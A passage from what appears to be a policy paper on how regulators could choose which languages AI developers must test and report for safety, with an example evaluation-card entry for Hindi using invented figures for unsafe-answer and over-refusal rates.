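Developers can leave out languages in which they expect their models to do badly if they are allowed to choose which ones to report. A regulator that makes the choice instead needs a method it can defend to speakers of the languages it leaves out.

The EU could use its 24 official languages, as Kanepajs and colleagues suggest for tests of ability. That list is easy to defend and requires no data, but it includes Irish, the first language of about 190,000 people in the EU, and leaves out Arabic, Turkish and Catalan, which has millions of speakers.

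A requirement could select languages by number of speakers, which is public and hard to manipulate, but many speakers of a widely spoken language may never use AI, or may use it in English. Usage better measures who is at risk, but only the company has the figures, so the regulator would need the power to demand them. Usage can also be low because a model works badly in a language, in which case the languages it handles worst would be tested least.

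In the position paper, the providers objected to a similar requirement to document a model's "reach", arguing that it confuses the number of users with the risk from the model. That is a reasonable objection to using popularity to judge how dangerous a model is, but it is much weaker when popularity is used to choose which languages to test, because the number of people who might get an unsafe answer depends on how many people use the language.

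Threat matters more when choosing languages to test for deliberate misuse. The Forum would consider where dangerous groups are active, which languages attackers are likely to exploit, the number of speakers, and the variety of scripts and language families. A company or an intelligence agency may know some of this, but a regulator could not easily publish its reasons. Choosing languages only because they have little text online would also miss the weaknesses of models like those Zhang and colleagues found to be least safe in English.

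A regulator could combine these methods by publishing a core list based on number of speakers, adding any language above a usage threshold, and drawing a few more at random after the developer has finished the model. The random draw makes it risky to neglect any language. Suppose 80 languages are off the list and the model is weak in eight of them. Drawing five gives a 42% chance of picking at least one weak language, and drawing ten raises it to 67%. With a new draw for every model, a developer that kept neglecting those eight languages would probably be caught within a few releases.

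### What one entry should contain

Uppadhyay and colleagues call for a standard multilingual evaluation card. For safety results, each language could have one short entry. The example below uses invented numbers.

| Field | Entry for Hindi |
|---|---|
| Model and set-up | Final release version, without product filters |
| Language, variety and script | Standard Hindi in Devanagari; no test of Hindi in Latin letters |
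| Origin of prompts | English prompts, machine-translated and then corrected by two native speakers |
| Harmful prompts and failures | 520 prompts, 31 unsafe answers |
| Unsafe response rate | 6.0% (95% interval: 4.2% to 8.3%) |
| Same prompts in English | 16 unsafe answers (3.1%); 8 prompts failed in both languages |
| Over-refusal | 14 of 300 harmless prompts, or 4.7% (95% interval: 2.8% to 7.7%) |
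| Human graders | Two per answer, who agreed on 505 of 520; a third settled the rest |
| Model judge compared with human graders | Caught 24 of 31 unsafe answers; wrongly flagged 5 of 489 safe ones |
| Planned or exploratory | Planned before testing, as one of 12 languages; no retests |

A reader can work out from this entry that the model failed 23 prompts only in Hindi and eight only in English. The gap is 2.9 percentage points, with a margin of error of 2.1, so the model is probably less safe in Hindi, though perhaps only slightly. The judge agreed with the human graders on 98% of answers but missed almost a quarter of the unsafe ones. The entry therefore uses the human grades, as Vij and colleagues did in the joint government test whenever people and the judge disagreed.

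If the developer later noticed a problem with Hindi written in Latin letters and ran 60 quick prompts, it would add a second entry and mark it exploratory. Readers would then know to wait for a larger test before drawing conclusions.

The Forum would also break the results down by type of harm. Dividing 520 prompts among 16 types leaves about 33 for each, so even a type with no failures could have a true unsafe response rate of about 9%. The developer could publish these counts, but comparing the types would require a much larger test. A regulator could collect all the entries in one spreadsheet, so that results for 40 languages would not make a system card much longer.
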